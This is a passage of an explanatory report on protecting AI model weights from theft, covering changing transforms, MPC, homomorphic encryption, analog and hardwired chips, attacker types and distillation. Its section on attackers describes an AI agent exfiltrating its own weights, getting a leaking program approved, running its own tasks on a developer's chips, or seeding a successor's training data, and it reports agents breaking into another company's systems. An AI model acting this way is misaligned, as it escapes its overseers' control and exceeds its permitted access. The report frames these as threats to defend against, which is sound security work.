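old W2 with new T W1:     W2 (T W1)      = | 1  0 |

| 1  1 |
```

The new parts still multiply to the original product, but a thief who copied `W₂` before the change and `TW₁` after it gets a different matrix. To combine the copies correctly, the thief needs the product of all the transforms applied in between. A participant knows the latest transform at their own boundary and can correct for a single change, so new participants have to wait for two changes before they join.

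In a transformer, the transforms fit between blocks because each block begins and ends with matrix multiplications. The normalization step in between needs a small modification. The software also has to transform both sides of the skip connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. This ties each stage to both of its neighbors, so a thief can't repair the boundaries one at a time and has to collect every stage within three consecutive time steps.

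### What the transforms cost and how well they protect

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, two small pretrained language models. At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.) At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable, but transforming a high-precision copy kept on disk fixed the problem. When the weights were transformed every 30 seconds, inference on the Llama model took about 3% longer and used 10% more GPU memory.

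The training tests used three sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Transforms that only rotated or reflected the numbers kept the final loss within 0.01 of that from ordinary training, and added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. Transforms that also stretched the numbers by up to about 10% made the loss clearly worse.

Training this way rules out Adam, which keeps a running average of squared gradients, because squaring removes the gradients' signs. The gradients (3, 3) and (3, −3) both have the squares (9, 9), but after a 45-degree rotation their squares are (0, 18) and (18, 0). So the software can't work out the average after a rotation from the average before it. Muon doesn't keep squares, and it makes the same updates with rotations as without them.

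A thief could also collect all the stages at different times, join them anyway and train the result until it works. When Long and colleagues tried this on the Llama model, the joined model started with a perplexity above 60,000, comparable to that of random weights. Reducing it to 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch, and reducing it to 17 took about 80%. If the same held for a model that cost $200 million to train, the thief would have to spend about $120 million, which would stop most participants but not a state.

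Another attack takes much less effort. If the same activations cross a boundary twice, the thief can compare the two versions and solve for the missing transform, just as a user can solve for a matrix from its inputs and outputs. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because data reaches the stages at random and the weights change during training. A thief could send false activations to force a match, but other participants could notice that they looked unusual.

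This defense seems weaker for a finished model, because training no longer changes its weights and a participant can also be a customer. The participant could submit the same few thousand tokens before and after a change, and the activations would look normal. Random routing would force them to make more attempts but wouldn't stop them.

Collusion is the other weakness. Long and colleagues give a formula for the chance that attackers hold every stage at some point during three consecutive time steps. If they control a share `p` of the machines, and the model has `S` stages with `R` copies of each, the chance is

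`(1 − (1 − p)^(3R))^S`

for each set of three. With 20 stages, it works out as follows:

| Attackers' share of the machines | 10 copies of each stage | 100 copies of each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 × 10⁻³¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1% | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 37% |
| 10% | 42% | Almost certain |

The paper's main stated assumption is an honest majority, but by its own formula a majority is far from sufficient. A large training run also needs many copies of each stage, and every extra copy gives attackers another chance. However, the formula assumes that machines move to new stages at every step. Leaving them in place, as the paper recommends, would help considerably.

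All the tests ran on a single machine that simulated the participants, and none covered side channels. A public run in 2025 trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet in stages, which shows that the basic setup works, but it tested ways to reduce communication rather than the transforms. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that if the method succeeds, nobody could inspect such a model's weights or switch it off.

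### Splitting every number among several servers

In the Pluralis design, each participant can read the weights of their own stage. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) hides even those weights by splitting each one into random-looking parts and giving the parts to different servers, which calculate with them without putting them back together.

One common version uses three servers. For example, a weight might be 7 and an input 5, with only the last two digits of every result kept. The owner splits 7 into the random parts 62, 31 and 14, which add up to 107, or 07 when shortened to two digits. The input becomes 18, 40 and 47, which add up to 105, or 05. Each server receives two of the three parts of each number. A server that holds 62 and 31 has no information about the weight, because the missing part could be anything from 0 to 99.

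Multiplying the two sums gives nine products, and the servers can cover all nine between them:

| Server | Parts it holds | Calculation | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First and second | 62×18 + 62×40 + 31×18 = 4,154 | 54 |
| B | Second and third | 31×40 + 31×47 + 14×40 = 3,257 | 57 |
| C | Third and first | 14×47 + 14×18 + 62×47 = 3,824 | 24 |

The results add up to 135, and the last two digits, 35, equal 7 × 5. Each server then adds a random mask to its result, chosen so that the three masks cancel, and sends the masked result to one neighbor. Every server again holds two parts of the answer, ready for the next calculation.

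A matrix multiplication works the same way, and each server can add up its products before it sends anything. Each server can group terms to do two multiplications instead of three, so the three servers together do six times the original arithmetic. They also work with whole numbers that are typically 64 bits long, whereas AI chips get most of their speed from arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer.

The communication is harder to reduce. In a model with 600 matrices of 10,000 × 10,000, or 60 billion weights, each server has to send 10,000 numbers of 8 bytes per matrix for every token in the forward pass. It sends as many again in the backward pass, for a total of 96 megabytes per token. A training step on a million tokens would require each server to send 96 terabytes, which would take about a minute and a half even at a terabyte per second.

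That estimate leaves out the nonlinear functions. To apply ReLU, the servers have to determine whether a number is negative, which none of them can do from its own parts alone. They work through the number's bits together, passing messages back and forth. The attention layer's exponentials and divisions need even more messages. Any two of the three servers could combine their parts and read every weight, so different organizations should run them, and the machines will often be in different buildings. If each of 100 layers needed ten exchanges of 10 milliseconds, one forward pass would include 10 seconds of waiting for messages.

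Long and colleagues rejected cryptographic protection for their system because it would require too much computation or communication at scale. The arithmetic above supports that judgment for frontier training. MPC is more plausible for a small model that several organizations own together and are willing to train slowly.

### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The owner encrypts the weights and data, and the server calculates on the encrypted numbers to produce the correct answer in encrypted form.

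A simplified version of a 2010 scheme by Marten van Dijk and three colleagues shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds to it a random multiple of the key and a small even number called noise. The bit 1 might become 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714, and another 1 might become 4 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 409. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

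The server can multiply without the key. Multiplying 714 by 409 gives 292,026, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 101. That is odd, so the owner correctly decrypts a 1. But the remainder has grown, because multiplying the encrypted numbers also multiplies their remainders, 7 and 5. If the server multiplies by 409 again, the remainder should be 35 × 5 = 175, which is more than 101 and wraps around to 74. That is even, so the owner decrypts a 0 instead of a 1.

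Real schemes tolerate more noise, but each has a limit, and multiplication reaches it quickly. Sunscreen's *An Intro to Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Engineers* warns programmers that they must choose the scheme's settings and control the noise themselves. The alternative is bootstrapping, in which the server reduces a number's noise by running the decryption procedure on it in encrypted form, allowing calculations of any length. According to LIMSWiki's *Homomorphic encryption*, an early implementation took about 30 minutes for each operation on a single bit, and later work has made the method many orders of magnitude faster.

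*Designs for practical SHE schemes based on Ring-LWR* describes one family of schemes that uses bootstrapping to refresh numbers quickly but handles few at a time, and others that handle many at once but refresh them slowly. Schemes that handle many numbers at once suit neural networks better. One example is CKKS, which gives approximate answers.

These many-at-once schemes provide addition and multiplication but no direct way to ask whether a number is negative. The server has to replace ReLU with a polynomial, such as

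`0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x²`

which is a fair match for inputs between −1 and 1. For an input of 10, however, it gives about 52 instead of 10. A more complicated polynomial works over a wider range but needs more multiplications in a row, and therefore more refreshing.

Training is harder than inference. If the server is allowed to know the weights during inference, only the user's data needs encryption. Training with secret weights requires multiplying encrypted numbers by other encrypted numbers, in both the forward and backward passes. Inference also starts with fresh weights for each request, whereas each training update builds on the one before, so the noise in the encrypted weights would carry over from step to step. Over a run as long as that of DeepSeek's largest V4 model, which took roughly 350,000 steps, the server would have to refresh all of the weights repeatedly to reduce the noise.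 The Adam optimizer also adds a square root and a division for every weight.

Encrypted numbers also take up much more space than unencrypted ones. Suppose a scheme uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients of 1,500 bits each, which is realistic for long calculations. An encrypted block is two such polynomials, or 24.6 megabytes, and holds 32,768 numbers. That is 750 bytes per number, compared with 2 bytes for an ordinary 16-bit weight. A trillion weights would take up 750 terabytes instead of 2.

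Dedicated chips can speed up the polynomial arithmetic, but they still have to move all this data. Reading 750 terabytes at the speed of an H100's memory, about 3 terabytes per second, takes more than four minutes. Spreading the model over 1,000 chips would reduce the reading time to a quarter of a second per pass, not including the calculations. Blocks with less room for noise are smaller, but the server has to refresh them sooner.

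With a LoRA add-on to a public model, only the add-on has to be secret, and an add-on of 640,000 numbers would take up just 480 megabytes in encrypted form. But once the first layer uses the add-on, that layer's output is encrypted, so every later layer has to work on encrypted activations.

Encryption also leaves the weights exposed to whoever holds the decryption key. Several parties could each hold part of the key, but the secrecy of the weights would then depend on those parties not colluding, as it does in MPC.

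### The lattice results of November 2026

Homomorphic encryption also depends on a mathematical assumption that became less certain on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic published new results on lattices. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* confirms that most modern schemes rely on lattice problems such as Learning With Errors (LWE). In LWE, an attacker sees many linear equations whose unknowns are a secret list of numbers, each equation off by a small random amount. The equations would be easy to solve without these errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve them with the errors when there are enough unknowns.

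The most widely used schemes rely on a structured version, Ring-LWE. It produces a block of equations by shifting one list of `n` numbers and flipping some signs, so the computer stores `n` numbers instead of `n²`. Anthropic's result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of structure when `n`, the degree of the ring, is a power of two, the usual choice in homomorphic encryption.

For a fixed number of structured components, the algorithm's running time grows as `n` raised to a power proportional to `log n`. Ignoring constants, that is `2^64` for `n` = 256 and `2^256` for `n` = 65,536. If the time grew as `2^n`, these figures would be `2^256` and `2^65,536`.

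Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still consider Ring-LWE hard for quantum computers. After reading it, Aaronson added that the running time also grows exponentially with the number of components (the rank), as Tsai (2026) records in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The result's importance for encryption may depend on whether someone can remove this exponential growth. The growth is less reassuring for Ring-LWE than for other structured problems, because Ring-LWE uses the smallest ranks.

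The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of cryptographers, several of whom had seen the results two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) confirms that the attack applies to some versions of Ring-LWE. For the American cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the panel describes the computation required as "galactic". Against their weakest settings, the attack would need far more than `2^1000` quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether it will become practical. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises users of the standards to change nothing for now.

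Those assessments concern standards whose rings have degrees between 256 and 1,024. Homomorphic encryption uses much larger rings, and longer calculations require even larger ones. The new attack's advantage over older ones grows with the degree, so the result deserves closer attention for homomorphic encryption than for ML-KEM. But the new attack also takes longer on a larger ring, so its greater advantage doesn't mean that homomorphic encryption is closer to being broken. CIRG estimated the computation required only for the two standards.

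*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) also derives an attack that would run on ordinary computers. The derivation, written mostly by ChatGPT, builds on the recent refutation of a major conjecture about how hard logic problems are. It first targets Ring-LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones, then extends the method to others. The paper doesn't claim a practical attack, and the method would overtake existing ones only at astronomically large problem sizes.

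A thief could copy encrypted weights now and wait for better attacks or a large quantum computer. Most models will be obsolete by then, so this matters less for weights than for medical records or state secrets. Lattices without the special structure would be safer. Anthropic found no better attack on them, and CIRG regards Anthropic's other results as evidence in their favor. But without that structure, homomorphic encryption would lose the compact storage and fast multiplication that make it usable.

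### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who could obtain the weights | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| Stages with changing transforms | Participants who collect every stage at nearly the same time, or who can match activations | 1.6% more time, simulated with up to 1.5 billion parameters |
| MPC with three servers | Any two of the servers together | Six times the arithmetic, plus 96 megabytes sent per server per token in the 60-billion-parameter example |
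| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever holds the key | About 375 times the memory in the example above, plus constant refreshing |
| TEE on Blackwell GPUs | Whoever can compromise the chips or the approved program | 11 to 24% more time, measured with up to 43 billion parameters |

For a frontier model, MPC and homomorphic encryption would each add far more than 20% to the cost, the most that Petrie and Aarne thought developers might accept. The Pluralis design adds well under 20%, but it was made for many strangers who each contribute a little. A single company that ran all the stages in its own data center would hold them all at the same time, so the transforms would hide nothing from it. It would still need protected chips to keep the weights from its own staff.

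## Analog learning chips and chips with weights built into the circuit

The methods so far all store weights as numbers, which a thief can copy exactly. Some chips instead make each weight a physical feature. An analog learning chip represents each weight by how easily a tiny device conducts electricity, and training physically changes the device. In a chip with built-in weights, the weights are part of the circuit and can't change after manufacture.

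### How a grid of devices multiplies and learns

An analog chip places a device, such as a memristor, wherever a row wire crosses a column wire. To multiply, it applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. Each device passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance, and each column wire adds up the currents that reach it. In simplified units:

```
               column 1    column 2
row 1 (1 V)        3           1
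row 2 (2 V)        2           4
current            7           9
```

The first column carries 1×3 + 2×2 = 7 and the second 1×1 + 2×4 = 9. The grid has multiplied a vector by a matrix without moving any weights. If the chip applies voltages to the columns and measures the currents on the rows, the same grid multiplies by the transposed matrix, as the backward pass requires. Conductance can't be negative, so designers commonly use two devices per weight and subtract one current from the other.

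Voltage pulses update the weights in place, each raising or lowering a conductance by a small step. A method from 2016 updates the whole grid at once. The rows carry pulses for the layer's inputs, the columns carry pulses for the errors, and a device's conductance changes only when pulses on its row and column coincide. This would be ideal for keeping the weights secret, because neither the gradient nor the new weight ever exists as a number.

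*Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing weight updates in the analog grid is too imprecise for large models. If two examples change a weight by +10.0 and −9.9, the correct total is 0.1, and a small error in either change can be larger than that. The paper's design therefore uses the grid only for the forward and backward multiplications. Digital circuits compute the gradients, run an optimizer such as Adam, and save up changes that are too small for a pulse. If the smallest step is 0.01 and each update calls for 0.004, the chip sends one pulse after the third update and carries over 0.002. With Adam, digital memory has to hold at least three numbers per weight: the two running averages and the saved-up change.

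### What analog chips have learned so far

Experiments on physical devices remain very small. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) reports training networks on up to 8,064 memristors, or about 4,000 weights, to distinguish four species of bear. A pretrained software network first reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, so the memristors had to learn only the final classification. Two layers of memristors trained with a backward pass reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for software. Two methods that need no backward pass reached 89.5% and 89.6%.

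At each step, an ordinary computer still measured every conductance, did the multiplications with the measured values, calculated the gradients and chose which devices to pulse. In a single-layer version, the grid did the multiplications itself. Accuracy averaged 69.5%, and it was no higher when the computer did the multiplications.

Other chips have also avoided parts of the training step. The chip in *Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) trained only the second of two layers. Only one of the earlier experiments reviewed by Renaudineau and colleagues ran the backward pass in hardware, and it used six devices to learn a simple logic function. Wu and colleagues cite a larger experiment from 2015, with 165,000 weights in another type of memory, but a trillion-parameter model has about 6 million times as many weights.

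Simulations have covered much larger models. Wu and colleagues used measurements of real devices to simulate the training of transformers with up to 123.6 million parameters. The error was higher than in digital training at every size, but as the models grew, it fell almost as fast as it did in digital training. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) describes a much smaller simulation, of 640 weights on an unusually precise device. The simulated network recognized handwritten digits with 95.3% accuracy, compared with about 96.1% in software.

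Uneven updates are one of the main obstacles. An upward pulse may change a conductance by 3 units and a downward pulse by only 2, so opposite updates don't cancel. Renaudineau and colleagues avoided this problem by using only downward pulses. To raise a weight, they lowered the conductance of the device whose current the circuit subtracts. But after 2,000 to 3,000 such pulses, a device responds erratically and needs resetting. In a 350,000-step run like that of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, each device could receive only about one pulse per hundred steps without needing a reset.

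Many devices also offer too little precision for training. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training typically needs at least 8 bits of precision, or 256 levels of conductance, while a common type of memristor offers about 4 bits, or 16 levels. Its method compensates by using several grids, each of which learns to correct the error left by the others.

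The converters that turn digital numbers into voltages, and currents back into digital numbers, also add errors by cutting off large values and rounding small ones. Wu and colleagues assumed fairly precise converters, with 16 bits for inputs and 9 for outputs, and didn't count the energy or space these would take. Their simulation therefore doesn't show that analog training would save energy overall.

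Conductances also drift after training. In Renaudineau and colleagues' tests, about 9% of devices drifted by at least 3 microsiemens in 90 days, on a scale from 16 to 100. One trained network lost about three percentage points of accuracy over a similar period, while another showed no loss in two months.

### Weights that die with the chip

No two analog devices are exactly alike. *Toward memristive in-memory computing* explains that training on the chip can compensate for these differences, and even for some broken devices. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton pointed out that if learning adapts to one chip's imperfections, the weights are of little use on any other chip. He called such computation "mortal" because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). Ordinary weights are "immortal" in this sense because any suitable computer can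 run them.

Suppose a faulty amplifier on chip A doubles the current from one column. Training compensates by halving that column's conductances. If someone copies those conductances to chip B, whose amplifier works properly, the column's output is half what it should be. Transferring the model would require distillation, in which chip B is trained to reproduce chip A's outputs, but a thief who can see those outputs could use distillation too.

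*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) presents mortality as a drawback accepted in exchange for large energy savings. The drawback would be serious for a frontier developer, which would have to train every copy of the model separately. If a chip failed, its part of the model would be lost, because a checkpoint would not work properly on the replacement.

Existing memristors are far from mortal in this sense. In the bear experiments, the computer ran the two-layer networks using the measured conductances, so the learned weights worked outside the grid. Renaudineau and colleagues also took the weights of one trained network, rounded them to six levels and programmed them into memristors by a conventional method. This copy scored 90.07%, compared with 90.62% for the original weights. A much larger network might not copy as well, but a thief could measure a chip's imperfections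 and correct for them, or train the copy a little more.

### Reading conductances through the grid's own wires

Leaving out the read command doesn't protect the weights in an analog grid, because every multiplication also reads them. If someone applies 1 volt to the first row of the example above and nothing to the second, the column currents are 3 and 1, which are the first row's conductances. This is the same as querying a layer with chosen inputs, and reading the whole grid takes one measurement per row.

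Secrecy therefore depends on the circuits around the grid, which would have to block such inputs from outside and keep each layer's inputs and outputs on the chip. In Wu and colleagues' design, the digital circuits also handle the gradients, so they would need the same protection as an ordinary accelerator.

Analog weights are easier to steal in one respect. A GPU's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but memristors keep theirs for months. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) warns that this makes it more likely that someone will extract the weights. Cutting the power or erasing a key wouldn't protect them, so a tamper-proof enclosure would have to reset every memristor before an intruder got in.

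Attackers may be able to learn about the weights from a chip's power use, without touching the grid's wires. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) lists several studies of power-analysis attacks on memristor grids and other chips that compute in memory. In an ideal grid, the total power reveals only the sum of each row's conductances. With 1 volt on the first row of the example, the grid draws 3 + 1 = 4 units of power, and no choice of inputs separates the 3 from the 1. To get individual weights, an attacker would need signals from single columns or their converters.

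The 2023 survey describes a defense based on wear. Each reading slightly degrades some memristors, so an attacker who makes too many queries spoils the weights. But the owner's use spoils them too, so the chip needs frequent reprogramming. Memristors that withstand more readings also weaken this defense. Renaudineau and colleagues read each memristor about 45,000 times in 25 hours, and accuracy stayed within roughly half a percentage point of its starting value.

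Encrypting the conductances would protect the weights on a stolen chip while it was switched off. But the grid can't multiply with encrypted conductances, so the chip would have to decrypt the weights and reprogram the devices before each use. That would take time and energy and leave the weights exposed throughout training.

*Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) proposes scrambling the order of the weights with a secret key and reports initial tests on handwritten digits. A thief who measured the conductances would learn the weights' values but not their order. But if the thief could also run the chip and see one layer's outputs, they could restore the order of that layer's columns by calculating each column's output and matching it to the ones they saw. The design also includes watermark columns, which help an owner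 prove that stolen weights are theirs but don't prevent theft.

*Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2024 attack that uses a logic solver against defenses of this general kind in in-memory chips. MIT's in-memory chip has stronger protection against power measurements because it splits bits into random shares, but that chip is digital, and the method doesn't carry over directly to a conductance.

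### Chips manufactured for one model

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds a finished model's weights into a chip's circuits. Its first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), HC1 generates close to 17,000 tokens per second, which Taalas says is 73 times as fast as an NVIDIA H200 while using a tenth of the power. Taalas acknowledges that storing the weights at only 3 and 6 bits made the model's answers somewhat worse.

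A second chip, HC2, uses 4-bit weights and is meant for models of about 20 billion parameters. Taalas planned to put a frontier model on this generation of chips by winter. At 20 billion parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would need about 50 chips. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a simulated speed for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 spread over several chips. Chips with built-in weights still hold far larger models than analog chips do. Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026) reports that the analog MLX300, whose design TetraMem had just finished in October 2026, holds up to 64 million parameters.

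HC1 can't train its built-in weights, but customers can adapt the model a little. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that customers can change how much text the model considers at once and add LoRA matrices, which the chip keeps in ordinary rewritable memory. Taalas presents HC1 as a chip for running models, so customers presumably train the matrices on GPUs. Training them there requires a second copy of the base model, which the GPUs would also have to protect if it were secret.

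A chip with built-in weights needs no command that outputs them, so it could meet the first meaning of "unreadable", but it is much weaker against physical attack. A thief could grind the chip down layer by layer and photograph the circuits with an electron microscope. The Taalas product page gives HC1's area as 815 square millimeters, and SiliconANGLE reports that only two of its more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. If those two layers contain the weights and each pixel covers 10 nanometers, the thief would need to record about 16 trillion pixels, which would take 19 days at 10 million pixels per second. The thief would also have to work out how the circuits represent numbers, but could practice on HC1, whose weights are public.

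Nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers a model's weights by imaging a Taalas chip. But every chip made for a model contains the same weights, so a thief could destroy several chips while imaging them and combine the images. An enclosure that detects tampering can't erase the weights, because they are part of the wiring. Photographing a memristor would reveal much less, because the conductance that stores its weight depends on atomic-scale details.

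The factory is another weak point because it has to receive the weights as part of the chip's design, and anyone who copies the design files has the model. An owner could instead build a public model into the chip and keep only the LoRA matrices secret. The factory would never see these matrices, and they would disappear when the power went off.

### Whether built-in weights are too inflexible

In June 2026, Gloria Z, a fellow of the technical governance program at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered chips with built-in weights as a way to guarantee that a machine can only run approved models and can't train new ones. MIRI is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and it doesn't necessarily share her views. She argued that such chips were "theoretically possible" but would be extremely restrictive and need a custom manufacturing process. Frontier developers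 need flexible hardware because they often change their architectures and release new models, and because demand for each model rises and falls.

Her point about manufacturing now looks too pessimistic. By February 2026, Taalas had demonstrated HC1, which is made with a standard TSMC process. Kaitchup reports that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into working cards in about two months, although SiliconANGLE says it takes two months to get a design ready for the factory. Either way, each new chip is much less of a custom product because only two layers change.

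Her other points still hold for frontier models. A developer that replaced its model every few months would also have to replace its chips, and it couldn't use the chips for another model when demand changed. Nobody has yet shown a frontier-size model built into a chip. The LoRA matrices make the chips more useful, but they also weaken the guarantee she wanted, because a customer could use them to change how an approved model behaves.

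AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026, though it said the deal still needed regulatory approval. It plans to install Taalas chips next to its GPUs. The chips with built-in weights could then serve a popular model that rarely changes, while the GPUs run newer models and do all the training.

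## How the risks of theft and misuse would change

Copying an ordinary checkpoint is much like copying any other large file. If readable weights exist only inside the accelerators, someone who breaks into the servers gets encrypted data. How much this reduces the risk depends on who the intruder is and whether they needed the weights.

### Five kinds of attacker

The hardware would most limit hackers who control the host remotely. They could read its disks, memory and network traffic, but these would contain only ciphertext, and they couldn't physically tap its wires. This protection matters more as AI makes hackers more capable. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes an activist with stolen access keys, criminals working for money and a state spy who each used AI to attack several victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators.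 RAND's security levels rank attackers partly by team size, so they may now rank small teams too low. A design that doesn't trust the host stays secure however many flaws AI finds in the host's software. Hackers could still delete checkpoints or steal the login of someone who controls the key service.

An employee is harder to stop, because although most researchers could do without the power to copy a checkpoint, somebody has to approve programs, register replacement chips and run the key service. The hardware limits the people who could steal the model to these few, and the developer can require several of them to agree on every change. Suppose each of five approvers has a 1% chance of being corrupt. If one signature is enough, the chance that at least one approver is corrupt and can act alone is 4.9%. If the system requires three signatures, the chance that at least three are corrupt is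 about 1 in 100,000. The real chance would be higher, because a foreign intelligence service that recruits one approver may well try the others.

Data-center operators could no longer read the weights with their administrative tools. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a "Trust Dilemma" among three parties. Users want their data kept private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators need protection from harmful code that customers might run. A TEE helps the users and owners but makes it harder for the operator to see what the code is doing. The operator can also open the machine, and the cheap attacks on server memory require little more than that. Current hardware therefore defends well against careless or curious operators but poorly against those willing to tamper with their own machines.

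A state that seizes the machines can study them for years. An enclosure that erased its keys before the state could extract them would leave it with only encrypted checkpoints, but nobody has built one for AI accelerators. The state might also order the keyholders to hand over the keys. Keeping enough keyholders abroad would protect a model on rented machines in a hostile country, but it would not protect a model from its developer's own government. Against a state, the hardware mainly delays theft, and the delay is useful because models soon become obsolete.

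An AI model trying to copy itself faces the same obstacles as a human intruder. A model can't read its own weights just by running, so it would have to use its tools to take over a server and send the files elsewhere. This is a practical concern, because the independent evaluator METR reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents acted outside their bounds and broke into another company's systems. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous agents among the possible insiders in a data center.

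Hardware that never outputs readable weights would prevent an agent from copying its own weights directly, even if it controlled the whole host. The agent might still get approval for a program that leaks the weights, especially if it had helped write the program. It could also do harm without moving its weights, by running its own tasks on the developer's accelerators. Or it could write training examples for a successor that someone else trains, which requires sending out only text.

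### Why theft makes misuse easier

The only safeguard in a model's weights is its training to refuse some requests. The filters that check prompts and answers are separate programs, and the logs and bans belong to the account system. A thief who copies the weights avoids the filters, logs and bans, and can remove the refusals with further training. The developer can't see how the thief uses the copy, fix a flaw in it or withdraw it.

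All these safeguards stay in place when a customer only rents access to the model, so hardware that prevents theft of the weights also prevents misuse that depends on stealing them to escape the safeguards. It doesn't stop a renting customer who gets past the filters.

### Code and research methods

Hiding the weights doesn't hide the methods that produced them. Researchers can carry an idea to a rival company in their heads, and training code is much quicker to steal than weights. At 10 kilobytes per second, a trillion-parameter model would take years to leave a data center, but 10 megabytes of training code would take 17 minutes. Someone who stole the code would still have to pay for the training, so it is worth little to a criminal gang but could be very valuable to a state or company that already has the chips.

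### Training a rival model on the answers

Distillation requires only a model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their requests with other customers'. Some prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, and others asked it to grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

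That was in February 2026, and Anthropic's later counts were much higher. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that the company told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives the totals from Anthropic's September report:

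| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

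The two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping periods. Either its traffic rose sharply in July, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to it. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would yield 151 billion tokens. That is about a sixth of the minimum needed to copy a trillion 16-bit weights exactly, though a developer doesn't need an exact copy to make a good product.

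NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made broader accusations in September. It named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025, among the models DeepSeek copied.

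China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, defended distillation as a common way to make models smaller. He saw the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The counts come from Anthropic, a competitor of the accused companies, and they measure how much data the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. But even if Anthropic had overcounted tenfold, distillation would still be happening on a large scale.

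Defenses against distillation have improved without any change to the hardware. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. A 90% cut would reduce Alibaba's three-month total to 15 million exchanges, close to the figure for all three developers in February.

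Anthropic's measures against distillation mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. New accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation, which distillers had done to try repeatedly to extract the reasoning. Filters block tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests, so that repeated attempts cost money.

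Distillers can still buy conversations from a model's ordinary customers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct querying. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, but an honest customer under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing it.

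Hiding a model's weights does not stop distillation, and the hardware that hides them could make distillation harder to detect. Developers look for it by checking for thousands of similar prompts from connected accounts. If a TEE hides prompts from everyone but the user, only the protected program can compare them across accounts.

### A stolen chip that still works

A thief who steals an accelerator that already holds the weights may be able to use the model without reading them, if the accelerator runs the model for anyone who connects to it.

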